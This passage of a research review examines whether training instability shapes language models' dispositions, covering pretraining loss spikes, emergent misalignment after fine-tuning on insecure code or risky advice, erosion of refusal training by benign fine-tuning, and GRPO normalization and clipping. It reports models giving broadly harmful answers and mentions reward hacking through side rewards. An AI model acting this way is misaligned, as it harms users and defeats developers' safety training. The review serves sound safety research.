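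Repetition didn't consistently lead to spikes. A sequence that caused a spike in a large model might not cause one in a smaller model trained on the same data, and a spike could disappear when the developers reshuffled the data. They removed every document in which a string of up to 13 tokens repeated 32 times or more, and ignored the loss on any such sequences that remained. This made gradient spikes rarer but didn't eliminate them.

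OLMo 2 trained much more smoothly than OLMo-0424, but the two differed in at least eight stability fixes as well as in their data. The developers tested some of the fixes separately, using a spike score, the percentage of steps on which a quantity is at least seven standard deviations from its recent average. In a test run designed to spike quickly, a new weight initialization lowered the gradient's spike score from 0.40 to 0.03. These tests didn't measure what the models had learned, so they don't show whether any of the fixes changed behaviour.

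A spike in the average loss can come from very few tokens. Chen and colleagues found that a small number of tokens had losses above 100 during fast spikes. If 0.2% of tokens have a loss of 100 and the rest have a loss of 3, the average is 3.19. When they ignored as little as 0.2% of tokens, the visible spikes disappeared but the model learned more slowly, so a smooth curve obtained this way doesn't indicate a healthier run.

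Instability might also be visible in the weights or activations of a finished model. *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024) looked for the causes of instability in an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion weights. The activations shrank over the course of training, especially in the early layers. When a vector is half as long, the same small change to it has twice the effect after normalization, so gradients grow as activations shrink. Meanwhile, a few activations became much larger than the rest, including ten in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

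Merrill conjectures that both changes could make training unstable, but the analysis covers only one run. Such outliers alone also can't show that a run was unstable, because earlier work had reported outliers as a general feature of pretrained language models.

### Restarts and discarded branches

According to *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the practice of restarting from a checkpoint and skipping some data goes back to PaLM, a large language model from Google. Restarting this way removes both the spike and some of the training data from the model's history.

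The *K2-Horizon* models show that the data alone only weakly determine spikes. Four of them trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, in two different orders. The model with 36 billion weights is sparse, meaning it uses only some of them for each token. In the table, "kept" spikes occurred during the training that led to the final model, and "discarded" ones occurred on branches that the developers abandoned.

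| Model | Data order | Peak learning rate | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 billion | A | 0.0004 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 36 billion, sparse | A | 0.0004 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 billion | B | 0.0003 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | B | 0.00015 | 100 | 5 | 13 |

The first two models trained on identical batches at every step with the same peak learning rate, but one had more than seven times as many spikes as the other. After the K2 Team rescaled the loss curves to end at the same level, all four curves followed almost the same path. So a run with hundreds of brief spikes can still make normal progress, at least as measured by its loss.

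Developers tend to remove severe spikes. The team rolled the largest model back to an older checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. The spikes left in a released model's history are therefore mostly the milder ones, so studying released models reveals little about what a severe spike would have done.

Near the end of the largest model's first phase, the success of a restart depended heavily on the exact state of the model. The loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the team resumed from a checkpoint some 50 steps earlier. Of the six attempts that got back to the step where the loss had jumped, five spiked again within a few steps of it. A restart from 3,500 steps further back got past that step. New spikes appeared a little later, and the team resumed more than forty times from one checkpoint before succeeding from an earlier one.

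The timing of spikes depends partly on the learning rate. In *K2-V2*, where the learning rate fell throughout pretraining, most spikes came in the first 40% of the run. Most of the K2-Horizon models kept their peak rate, and their spikes continued until late in training. After a late spike, less training remains to undo its effects, so a study of the traces spikes leave should record when each one happened. Some recent large models have finished pretraining without any spikes.

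### How long the optimizer remembers

Huang and colleagues came closer to testing the effects of spikes. In models with 60 million to 1 billion weights, small bumps in the loss coincided with gradients up to 1,000 times larger than usual. When they set these gradients to zero in the smallest model, its final perplexity (a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token) improved slightly. They conclude that gradient spikes harm training. But they removed extreme gradients throughout the run, so the result doesn't show what a single spike does. They also measured only how well the model predicts text.

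They also point out that a spike persists in Adam's running averages. How long it persists depends on β₂, the fraction of the average of squared gradients that Adam keeps at each step. With the β₂ of 0.999 in their simulation, a spike's contribution takes about 4,600 steps to fall to 1% of its initial size. With the K2 Team's β₂ of 0.95, it takes about 90 steps, so any lasting trace of a spike in such a run has to be in the weights.

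### Marin changes its architecture mid-run

Marin, an open AI lab, kept a model with a long history of spikes and changed its architecture to save it. The 32-billion-weight model had a design like Llama's, without QK norm. From early on, it spiked more than the lab's smaller models but kept recovering. The spikes became persistent around step 70,000, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

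The developers tried stricter gradient clipping, then a limit on the size of each update, and then skipping abnormally large updates. These measures made the spikes milder but didn't stop them. From step 80,000 they tried rebuilding the optimizer's running averages, which helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to Muon, which didn't work either. They then returned to the checkpoint at step 80,000 and added QK norm. The loss jumped once, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and never spiked again.

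After its unstable first 2.7 trillion tokens, Marin 32B continued from the same weights for another 3.8 trillion. The finished model averaged 65.2 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 63.2 for OLMo 2 32B, which has the same dimensions and had QK norm from the start. So a long unstable period doesn't prevent good benchmark scores. But the two models learned from different data, and there is no spike-free version of Marin 32B to compare against. QK norm may also have had other effects, such as the loss of long-context skill seen in OlmPool.

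The run also shows that a jump in training loss isn't always a sign of instability. Near step 190,000, in a first attempt at the final training stage, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. The developers traced the shift to poor shuffling, which had put similar documents close together.

### Divergence from random noise in the data

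If bad data cause both a spike and worse learning, spiking runs will look damaged even if the spike is harmless. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether bad data cause spikes by adding random tokens to clean text. They used models of 480 million to 5.2 billion weights without QK norm and ran each setting with 20 seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run on clean data diverged.

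Noise did cause divergence. Random tokens drawn from a set of only five were much more harmful than tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, whether the five were common or rare. Real web text contains similar noise, such as the long strings of digits and letters used as file codes. Deeper models diverged more easily, while width made little difference. With 5% noise, a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights diverged in 15% of runs.

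Chance still played a large part. In one example, four runs of the same model with 15% noise differed only in their random seeds. Two diverged, one had spikes and recovered, and one stayed smooth.

The researchers could tell these failures apart from those caused by a high learning rate. At step 1,000, they recorded the largest attention score, the number that QK norm keeps small. Settings with too high a learning rate began to produce divergences when this score passed about 4,000. With noisy data, the threshold was about 1,800, and the weights were smaller too. Measurements from an unstable run can thus help identify the cause of the instability. However, Zhang and colleagues took these measurements while the problem was developing, so they aren't evidence that the differences would survive recovery and billions of tokens of further training.

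In runs that never diverged, more noise in the training data still led to higher loss on clean text. QK norm prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had diverged without it. But cleaning the data gave the lowest loss, so a fix that stops the instability doesn't necessarily undo the effect of the noisy data that caused it.

### What a convincing test would need

To show that a spike has a lasting effect on the model, researchers would have to split a run into several copies shortly before the spike. Some copies would go through the spike and recover, while the others would avoid it. All would then get the same data and learning rate for the rest of training.

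None of the studies and developers' reports above includes such a test. Huang and colleagues compared runs with and without extreme gradients, but only by perplexity. PolyPythias has more behavioural measures, but its spiking and smooth runs differed from the first step. The K2 Team's repeated restarts came closest, by accident, because one of the six attempts passed the critical point while the other five spiked. Continuing both kinds of branch would have created a natural experiment, but the team discarded the spiking ones, as a developer trying to finish a model would.

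Lowering the learning rate or skipping data to avoid a spike would have effects of its own, so it would be cleaner to restart many copies of the model with tiny random changes to the weights and let chance decide which ones spike, as it seems to have done in the K2-Horizon run. The copies that spike may still have differed slightly beforehand, so researchers should check that the two groups behave alike just before the spike.

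The copies should also reach the same final loss, so that neither group is further along. This seems achievable, because the OLMo 2 developers tried four peak learning rates that gave different losses during pretraining, and all four runs ended at nearly the same loss once they had lowered the rate to zero. Their result doesn't cover unstable runs, because they had abandoned a fifth run, with a much higher rate, after it failed to recover fully from loss spikes.

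Benchmarks alone would be too narrow a test. Researchers could also give every copy the fine-tuning test suggested for the OlmPool models, in which two rules fit the examples equally well, and check how often each copy flatters a user or relies on a spurious correlation. Testing several checkpoints would keep researchers from mistaking ordinary fluctuations for an effect.

A study also needs about 16 copies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the standard deviation between ordinary copies, and about 64 to detect an effect half that size. Training this many copies is not feasible for the largest models, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments with 20 seeds per setting show that it is feasible for smaller ones.

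Detecting the trace of a spike in a released model would be harder than showing that the spike had an effect. A split-run experiment only has to show that the copies that spike differ from other copies with the same history. An outsider with a single finished model has no such copies, so the trace would have to stand out from the variation between seeds, data and architectures. It would also have to be specific to instability, since low scores like those of seed 4 could have many other causes.

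## Fine-tuning studies that measure misaligned behaviour

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller dataset. It takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat a run with different seeds and learning rates. Many also measure the model's behaviour as well as its loss, which makes fine-tuning the best source of direct evidence on dispositions. However, few fine-tuning studies were designed to examine instability, and most varied the learning rate or the training method without checking whether the run was near its stability threshold.

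### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues first reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, while models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not.

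The training data contain nothing about how to reply to a user who writes "I am bored", so a harmful reply to that message reflects a disposition. The usual test is to ask the model eight open-ended questions many times. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as about 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 4.7% for a coding model from Qwen, a family of open models made by Alibaba.

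### A turn in the learned direction

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the point in training at which misalignment appears. They used a low-rank adapter, which leaves the model's weights W frozen and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

The matrix B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the adapter's rank. The multiplier α is fixed. At rank 1, changing a matrix of 5,000 × 5,000 weights takes 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million. B is then a single vector, and researchers can follow its direction from one training step to the next.

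They compared the length of the gradient, the direction of this vector and the model's misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the direction measurement. For a given step, they subtracted the current vector from the vectors five steps earlier and five steps later, then computed the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The result is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns by a right angle and +1 if it reverses. A vector that wanders at random also averages about 0, so noise can look like a turn. Rao and colleagues therefore left out steps where the vector had barely moved.

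Turner and colleagues found a peak in the gradient and a turn in the vector, and linked both to the onset of misalignment. The adapter learned the misaligned direction within a narrow window of steps, and the change also appeared in how misalignment responded to scaling up the adapter. The peak matches the timing of changes in ordinary behaviour less closely. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Arnold and Lörch found in 2025 that behaviour changed well after the gradient peak, which made the peak an early warning. A delay is plausible because a vector can point in the misaligned direction before it is long enough to change many answers.

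The gradient can peak even when training is stable. Suppose an adapter has only two weights, a and b, and the loss is ½(1 − ab)², so training has to bring their product to 1. Let a start at 0.1 and b at 0, since adapters usually start with their B matrix at zero. The length of the gradient starts at 0.10, climbs to 0.54 when the product reaches one third, and falls to zero as the product approaches 1. This happens even with infinitely small steps, because the slope for each weight depends on the size of the other. The peak may therefore mean only that the adapter has started to learn.

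Halving the learning rate would help separate the two explanations. A peak caused by ordinary learning should appear at about the same value of learning rate times steps, while one caused by crossing the stability threshold should move or disappear.

### Repeated cycles of harmful and safe data

Rao and colleagues tested whether these signs recur when training alternates between harmful and safe data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some models trained on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, while others started and ended with the safe answers. The researchers used either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

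The risky answers caused emergent misalignment, but the supposed signs of it were unreliable. With the rank-32 adapters, the gradient had no clear peak apart from one near step 200 that Rao and colleagues consider spurious. The rank-1 vector turned sharply near step 200 in the first phase but not in later ones. Apart from that turn, its direction swung back and forth regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

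Differences in answer length explained most of an apparent lasting effect of the models' training history. After only 40 safe examples, the share of misaligned answers dropped sharply, and further training on risky answers failed to raise it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and training on risky answers could misalign the models again.

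Length may have affected the gradients too. Rao and colleagues found larger gradients on risky data and suggest that the model was resisting misalignment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that examples with short responses tend to score higher when a method relies on raw gradient updates. If Rao and colleagues measured gradients on the original answers, the risky answers were also short, so length could account for some of the difference.

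The results are a good reason not to treat a gradient peak as a general marker of misalignment, but they do not refute the original finding. They cover one model and mainly one dataset, although Rao and colleagues saw similar trends with medical advice. Rao and colleagues also compared the turn in the rank-1 vector with misalignment scores from the rank-32 runs, so the mismatch doesn't show that direction and behaviour fail to change together within a single run.

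The adapters also differed in how strongly their weights affected the model. By the formula above, the multiplier α/r was 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 2 for the rank-32 adapters. The rank-1 run also used twice the learning rate. If the gradient peak depends on the effective step size, it could appear with one kind of adapter and not the other.

### Broad and narrow solutions

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice tends to produce a broadly misaligned model, although the model could in principle learn to give bad advice only about medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who also ran the rank-1 experiments, argue that this happens because the broad solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one.

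A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights lowers the loss a lot. As an example of how efficiency could favour a disposition, let p be the size of a broad change that makes all advice worse, and q the size of a narrow change that makes only medical advice worse. Suppose a unit of p affects medical answers twice as much as a unit of q, and the model fits the training data perfectly when 2p + q = 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves p twice as far as q and ends at p = 0.4 and q = 0.2. The broad change then accounts for 80% of the bad medical advice and also worsens advice on every other subject. The split is the same at any learning rate low enough for training to converge, so optimization can favour one disposition over another without any instability.

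In this work, a solution is stable if random noise in the weights raises its loss only a little. The average effect of such noise depends on the mean curvature over all directions, whereas the stability threshold of gradient descent depends on the largest curvature, so the two measures can rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has curvatures of 10 and 10 in two directions, and another has 18 and 0. A random shift of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.050 on average at the first solution and by 0.045 at the second, so the second is slightly more robust to noise. But gradient descent can settle at the first with a learning rate of up to 0.2, and at the second only up to 0.11.

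If the broad solution withstands noise better, noisy training is more likely to stay there after reaching it. A higher learning rate would not necessarily rule out the narrow solution, because that depends on which of the two is sharper.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) tried to reach a less misaligned solution by changing the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using 29 schedules, in which the learning rate fell smoothly, restarted or cycled up and down. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

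On 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest such advantage was about 2 points out of 100, and a run's training loss largely predicted its score. On a set of 24 questions, the largest advantage was 17 points, so a difference found on a small test can easily disappear on a larger one. These results are evidence against an effect of the schedule, but only for one model, one dataset and one training method. Zhang and colleagues leave sharpness to future work, so it is also unclear whether any of their schedules made training unstable.

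### When the training method changes the disposition

Drake and Eberstadt found a much larger effect when they changed which weights were trainable. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, either by training a rank-32 adapter or by updating all the weights, with the same batch size and number of steps. Over four seeds, the models trained with the adapter gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned models.

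Full fine-tuning produced almost no misalignment at learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.00005. This was not simply because it learned less, since its training loss matched the adapter's at one of those rates. With adapters, misalignment fell as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a harmful persona that the model already has and that is somewhat useful for writing insecure code. Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn only the narrow skill. Whether the broad solution is easier to reach therefore depends on which changes the training method allows.

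The result also depends on the data and the model. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers. In Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights, rank made little difference. Drake and Eberstadt tried to reduce misalignment by steering a model away from the harmful persona while it trained on the medical advice, but misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%.

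This is strong evidence that the training procedure can change a disposition while the data stay the same, but the comparison doesn't depend on either method becoming unstable, so it isn't evidence about instability. Chance also matters, since with one of the five seeds the adapter-trained model gave misaligned answers only 0.12% of the time, no more than a model trained on secure code.

### Learning rate and the loss of safety training

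Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this even when the new data are harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) measured the effect in Llama-2-7b-Chat after one pass through Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The table shows how often the model then gave highly harmful answers on a safety test. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 0.3%.

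| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers at every batch size. These results also help separate the effect of the stability threshold from the effects of noise and distance. Larger batches mean fewer steps in one pass through the data, so distance, like batch noise, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

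This ratio is 37.5% lower for the higher learning rate with batches of 128 than for the lower learning rate with batches of 32. Yet the higher rate produced more harmful answers (34.2% compared with 20.6%). Distance and noise, measured this way, cannot explain the difference, so the lower stability threshold remains a possible cause. But the comparison does not include sharpness measurements, and the noise formula may not hold for optimizers other than SGD.

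Damage also increased with the learning rate in newer experiments. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 harmless examples that their method ranked as the riskiest in Dolly, another instruction dataset. The model gave harmful answers to 13.9% of test questions after training at a learning rate of 0.00001, and to 71.3% at 0.00005. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reported that harmfulness rose to a plateau at rates above 0.00005.

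A low learning rate is only a partial fix. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a Mistral model, which had the weakest safety training of those tested, lost much of that training even at a rate of 0.00002. Higher rates also improved accuracy on most of the fine-tuning tasks, so developers have a reason to use them.

### Sudden changes in smooth training

A model's safety can collapse suddenly even when training is stable. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples at a learning rate of 0.000005, which they chose because it gave a smooth path. As the model trained, they measured how far its weights moved in a "danger direction", the direction the weights had moved in a separate run on harmful answers.

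The weights first moved quickly in the danger direction, by a distance of about 6, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then slowed, but the score fell below 1. The model apparently stayed mostly safe up to a certain amount of drift, then lost its safety quickly beyond that. Llama-2-7B-Chat followed a similar pattern, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell more evenly on one of two datasets.

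*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for a slow start. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may at first cause no movement along safety-related directions, but the curvature of the loss then bends the path towards them. For example, suppose the loss is −x − 0.02xs, where x is movement along the task direction and s is movement along a safety-related direction. Both start at zero, where the loss has no slope in s. As x grows, that slope steepens and s begins to move. It reaches about 0.01 when x is 1 and about 1 when x is 10, so ten times as much movement on the task causes a hundred times as much movement in the safety-related direction.

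The paper calls its criterion the Alignment Instability Condition, but the bending doesn't involve overshooting and would occur even with infinitely small steps. A larger learning rate could make the bending worse simply by moving the weights farther.

### How much safety scores vary

All these comparisons depend on safety tests, whose results vary a lot. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and gave the models 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, two runs of a one-billion-weight Llama model that differed only in the seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests.

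Scores also varied between repeated tests of the same model when its answers were sampled at random, and they usually varied more after fine-tuning. The number of passes through the training data and the sampling temperature made a difference too. The learning-rate effect on Llama-2-7b-Chat, at 15 to 23 percentage points, is larger than the seed difference that Fraser and colleagues found. A gap of a few points between two single runs is not good evidence of a real effect.

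Fine-tuning did much less harm when the training data contained answers that the model itself had generated instead of human-written ones. The training settings were the same, so the damage came mainly from the new content in the human-written answers or from their format.

### What an earlier stage leaves behind

Developers often fine-tune a model in several stages, and a later stage may not remove what an earlier one taught. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using survey questions that majorities of two demographic groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They controlled what share of the training answers matched each group.

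The researchers trained three open models along five paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. One path stopped there. The other four added direct preference optimization (DPO), group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. DPO makes a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one, while GRPO compares the rewards of several answers sampled from the model.

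On questions covered by the training data, all five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If most of the training answers were Democratic, for instance, an even larger share of the model's answers were Democratic. DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least, while the reverse order exaggerated it strongly.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data could restore an even split between the groups, whatever the model had preferred before. DPO on balanced data left the model close to its earlier preference. In some training paths that included GRPO, no mixture of answers in the last stage could restore balance for certain starting models.

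Models with similar preferences could also differ in how easily those preferences changed. Liu and colleagues measured how often several interventions flipped the models' answers. They compared Llama-3.1-8B models that leaned Republican at the end of two-stage training. Under an intervention called Override, which does not change the weights, answers flipped 10% of the time in models that had been neutral after the first stage and 2% of the time in models that had leaned Republican from the start. Under an intervention that changed the weights, the rates were 36% and 20%.

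This resembles a trace, because a model's resistance to pressure gives some information about an earlier stage of its training. But a wide range of scores counted as leaning Republican, and models that leaned that way throughout may simply have ended with a stronger preference. The difference also reflects which answers a model was trained on, so it doesn't show that an unstable episode would leave a similar trace.

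### How pretraining affects what fine-tuning preserves

Pretraining can affect how much a model forgets during later fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Watts, Li and colleagues, explains that fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss by approximately ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. The approximation assumes that pretraining has already brought the gradient close to zero. Moving the weights by 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 200 raises the loss by 1, while the same movement at a curvature of 50 raises it by 0.25. A model in a flatter region should therefore forget less.

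Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to changes to their weights. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but 2% to 3% worse on several tests afterwards.

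Those checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training. To remove this confounder, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and lowered the learning rate to zero in each. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights, or fine-tuning at the same learning rate, did more damage to the models pretrained for longer. In OLMo models with seven billion weights, extra pretraining did not make the fine-tuned model worse within the range they tested, up to 3 trillion tokens. Kalra and colleagues found that curvature rose during most of OLMo-2 7B's pretraining. This rise might cause the growing sensitivity, but the connection is a conjecture.

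Watts and colleagues tested whether lower sharpness reduces forgetting in models of 20 to 150 million weights. Sharpness-aware minimization, higher learning rates, and schedules that keep the learning rate high until a short final decay all reduced forgetting. In one comparison, they fine-tuned models on computer code until the models performed equally well. Pretraining loss rose by 0.1 in the model pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization and by 0.5 in the one pretrained with AdamW.

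The advantage remained among models with equal pretraining loss. So the pretraining method can leave a difference that doesn't show up in the loss and appears only after fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues attribute the benefit of high learning rates to the edge of stability, but noise and distance could also contribute, as they do in other sweeps. Sharpness-aware minimization is better evidence for the role of flatness because it targets flatness directly.

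Both studies measured skills and loss rather than safety behaviour, so their results may not carry over to safety. Models learn to refuse mostly in training after pretraining, and weights in a flat region of the pretraining loss could still be in a steep region of the loss for refusing harmful requests. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* addresses safety more directly by controlling the shape of the loss during safety training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss on harmful content, which suggests that the safety behaviour has shifted to less influential weights and can still be recovered.

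To test whether flatter pretraining protects safety, researchers could pretrain pairs of models to the same loss, using one of these methods on only one model in each pair, and give both the same safety training. They could then fine-tune both on harmless data at several learning rates. If flatness helps, the model from the flatter region should keep refusing harmful requests at learning rates where the other model complies, and the difference should be larger than the variation between random seeds.

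## Stabilizing choices in reinforcement learning

Many developers finish a language model's training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward determines which of them become more likely. In mathematics, a simple program can assign the reward by checking the final result. Such a reward leaves many habits unspecified, including answer length, whether the model works in prose or in code, and how much its attempts vary. Training can change these habits without anyone intending it, and some of the changes come from parts of the algorithm meant to keep training stable.

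### How GRPO works

Most of the experiments use GRPO, one of the training methods in the study of value preferences. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, often 8 or 16. If r is an answer's reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, its advantage is:

A = (r − mean)/std

The mean and standard deviation come from the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

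The model usually goes through several updates on the same answers, so it drifts away from the version that wrote them. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let Lᵢ be the number of tokens in answer i. GRPO maximizes:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

Four parts of the method limit the updates or even them out:

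- Dividing by the standard deviation keeps advantages on a similar scale whatever the rewards are.
- Dividing by Lᵢ averages over an answer's tokens, so a long answer doesn't outweigh a short one.
- Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, or to lower it once ρ is below 1 − ε. A common value of ε is 0.2. This is not the same as gradient clipping.
- The KL penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

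Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the KL penalty is useful when the reward comes from a learned model, because such a model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on. A program that checks results doesn't have this weakness, so they left the penalty out. Several of the other experiments also left it out, so they can't show how the penalty affects behaviour.

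### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose one answer in eight is right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer has an advantage of about 2.65. If four in eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. Without division by the standard deviation, these advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5. The division therefore gives extra weight to a rare success on a hard question and to a rare failure on an easy one.

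*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates that dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the training signal that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. The estimate is for a collection of 215,608 maths problems, with difficulty measured by a Llama model's success rates. Because it is calculated from one fixed set of success rates, it doesn't show how the division would change what a model learns.

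If all eight answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) gives this as one reason GRPO failed to improve a model on questions it got confidently wrong.

A minor side reward can then have as much influence as correctness. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but one earns a bonus of 0.01 for being short. The standard deviation is proportional to the bonus, so dividing by it gives this answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only right one. Without the division, its advantage would be 0.00875. *EFRame* (2025) warns that side rewards can lead to reward hacking in this way, where a model learns to collect reward without doing the intended task.

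### Longer wrong answers

GRPO averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so it penalizes each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer a tenth as much as each token in a wrong 100-token answer. This favours longer wrong answers. It also favours shorter right answers, because it reinforces each of their tokens more strongly.

Liu and colleagues tested a version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by length and by the standard deviation. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on competition maths problems. Answers grew longer with both methods as the reward rose. GRPO's answers kept growing even when the reward was improving only slowly, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was about the same. Liu and colleagues argue that the normalization caused part of the growth in answer length, which other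 researchers had often read as a sign that a model was learning to reason.

Their comparison changes two things at once, but other work also suggests an effect on output length. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method that also spreads the advantage over an answer's tokens produced longer outputs using both right and wrong answers than using only right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the value of right and wrong answers for training and found the same accuracy trends with and without the correction for length. This choice therefore seems to affect how a model writes more than its accuracy.

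Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five popular implementations of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO builds on, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division improves numerical stability. In reinforcement learning, where lengths differ, the division creates a bias.

### Random rewards and old habits

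In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report surprising evidence about clipping. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned each reward at random, with even odds. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse.

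The Qwen model's tendency to write Python code seems to explain much of the gain. Before this training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Other models used code less successfully, as the table shows.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% |
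| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code eventually rose to 95.6% when it was trained with random rewards, but rose at first and then fell when it was trained with correct rewards. After 150 steps, both models were more accurate than before training, but code use had increased to 82% of the test problems with random rewards and decreased to 47% with correct rewards.

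More direct tests support a causal role for code. Making the model start each answer with a promise to use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, while the same prompt made the Llama models much less accurate. But code isn't the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only wrong answers that contained no Python, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose as much as when they rewarded any wrong answer.

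Random rewards are as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, so without clipping the average update is zero. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping shifts the update towards what the model already tends to do. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, while the limit for a token with a probability of 0.85 would be 1.02, above the maximum possible probability. The limit therefore restricts increases only for less likely tokens. When the model's usual approach works well, as with Qwen2.5-Math's use of code, accuracy improves.

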